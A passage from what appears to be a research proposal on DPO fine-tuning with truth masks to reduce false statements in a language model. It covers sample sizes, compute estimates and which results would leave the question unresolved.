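Showing that the gap shrinks as pairs are added takes still more data, because it means comparing two gaps. If their errors are independent, the variance doubles. Detecting a three-point change with σ = 15 would then require about 600 questions and ten runs each of plain DPO and the truth mask, at both the smallest and the largest data size. With five runs of each of the other five versions, the total is 65 runs.

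The 65 runs would take about 1,800 GPU hours, not counting pilot runs or grading, which is a lot but not unrealistic. This estimate assumes the same average time per run as the 2026 reproduction, which used about 140 GPU hours to train five methods on an eight-billion-parameter model with small adapters.

### Results that would leave the matter open

The experiment would fail if plain DPO did not improve on the untrained model, as happened with most methods in the 2026 reproduction. If training has little effect, the masks are unlikely to make a visible difference. A pilot should therefore confirm that plain DPO gives a clear gain on the independent grader before the other runs start.

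A gap that is not statistically significant would not show that two methods are equal, which matters most for the claim that self-derived masks do as well as labelled ones. Showing that the two are within 1.5 points of each other would require a 90% confidence interval for the gap that lies entirely between −1.5 and +1.5. If the methods really are equal, an 80% chance of getting such an interval requires about 1,400 questions and 20 runs of each method, assuming σ = 15 and τ = 1. With five runs, an interval from −1 to +4 would be compatible both with equality and with a substantial advantage for labels.

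The two tests could also disagree. If the log-ratios marked false spans well but self-derived masks didn't help, averaging within sentences might have removed the useful signal, and a mask on single tokens would be worth trying. If self-derived masks helped but the log-ratios marked errors no better than the reference model's probabilities did, the masks might help by removing unusual text that is harder to learn from. Neither outcome would support the full argument from token credit to factual answers.

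A gain for the truth mask would be equally inconclusive if it appeared only on the labeller's own scores, since the model could have learned what the labeller tends to accept. A gain in precision would also be inconclusive if it disappeared when the number of claims was held equal.

Even a clear result would directly apply only to the model tested. An implicit signal depends on how well the network already distinguishes recalled facts from invented ones, and a stronger model may do this better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the natural choice for comparison with earlier work, but it dates from 2024. If the truth mask helped that model and made no difference to a newer one, this might be because explicit labels matter less as models improve. Testing this would require training models of increasing ability on pairs with similar error rates, because a newer model's own answers would contain fewer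 false sentences for the mask to remove.
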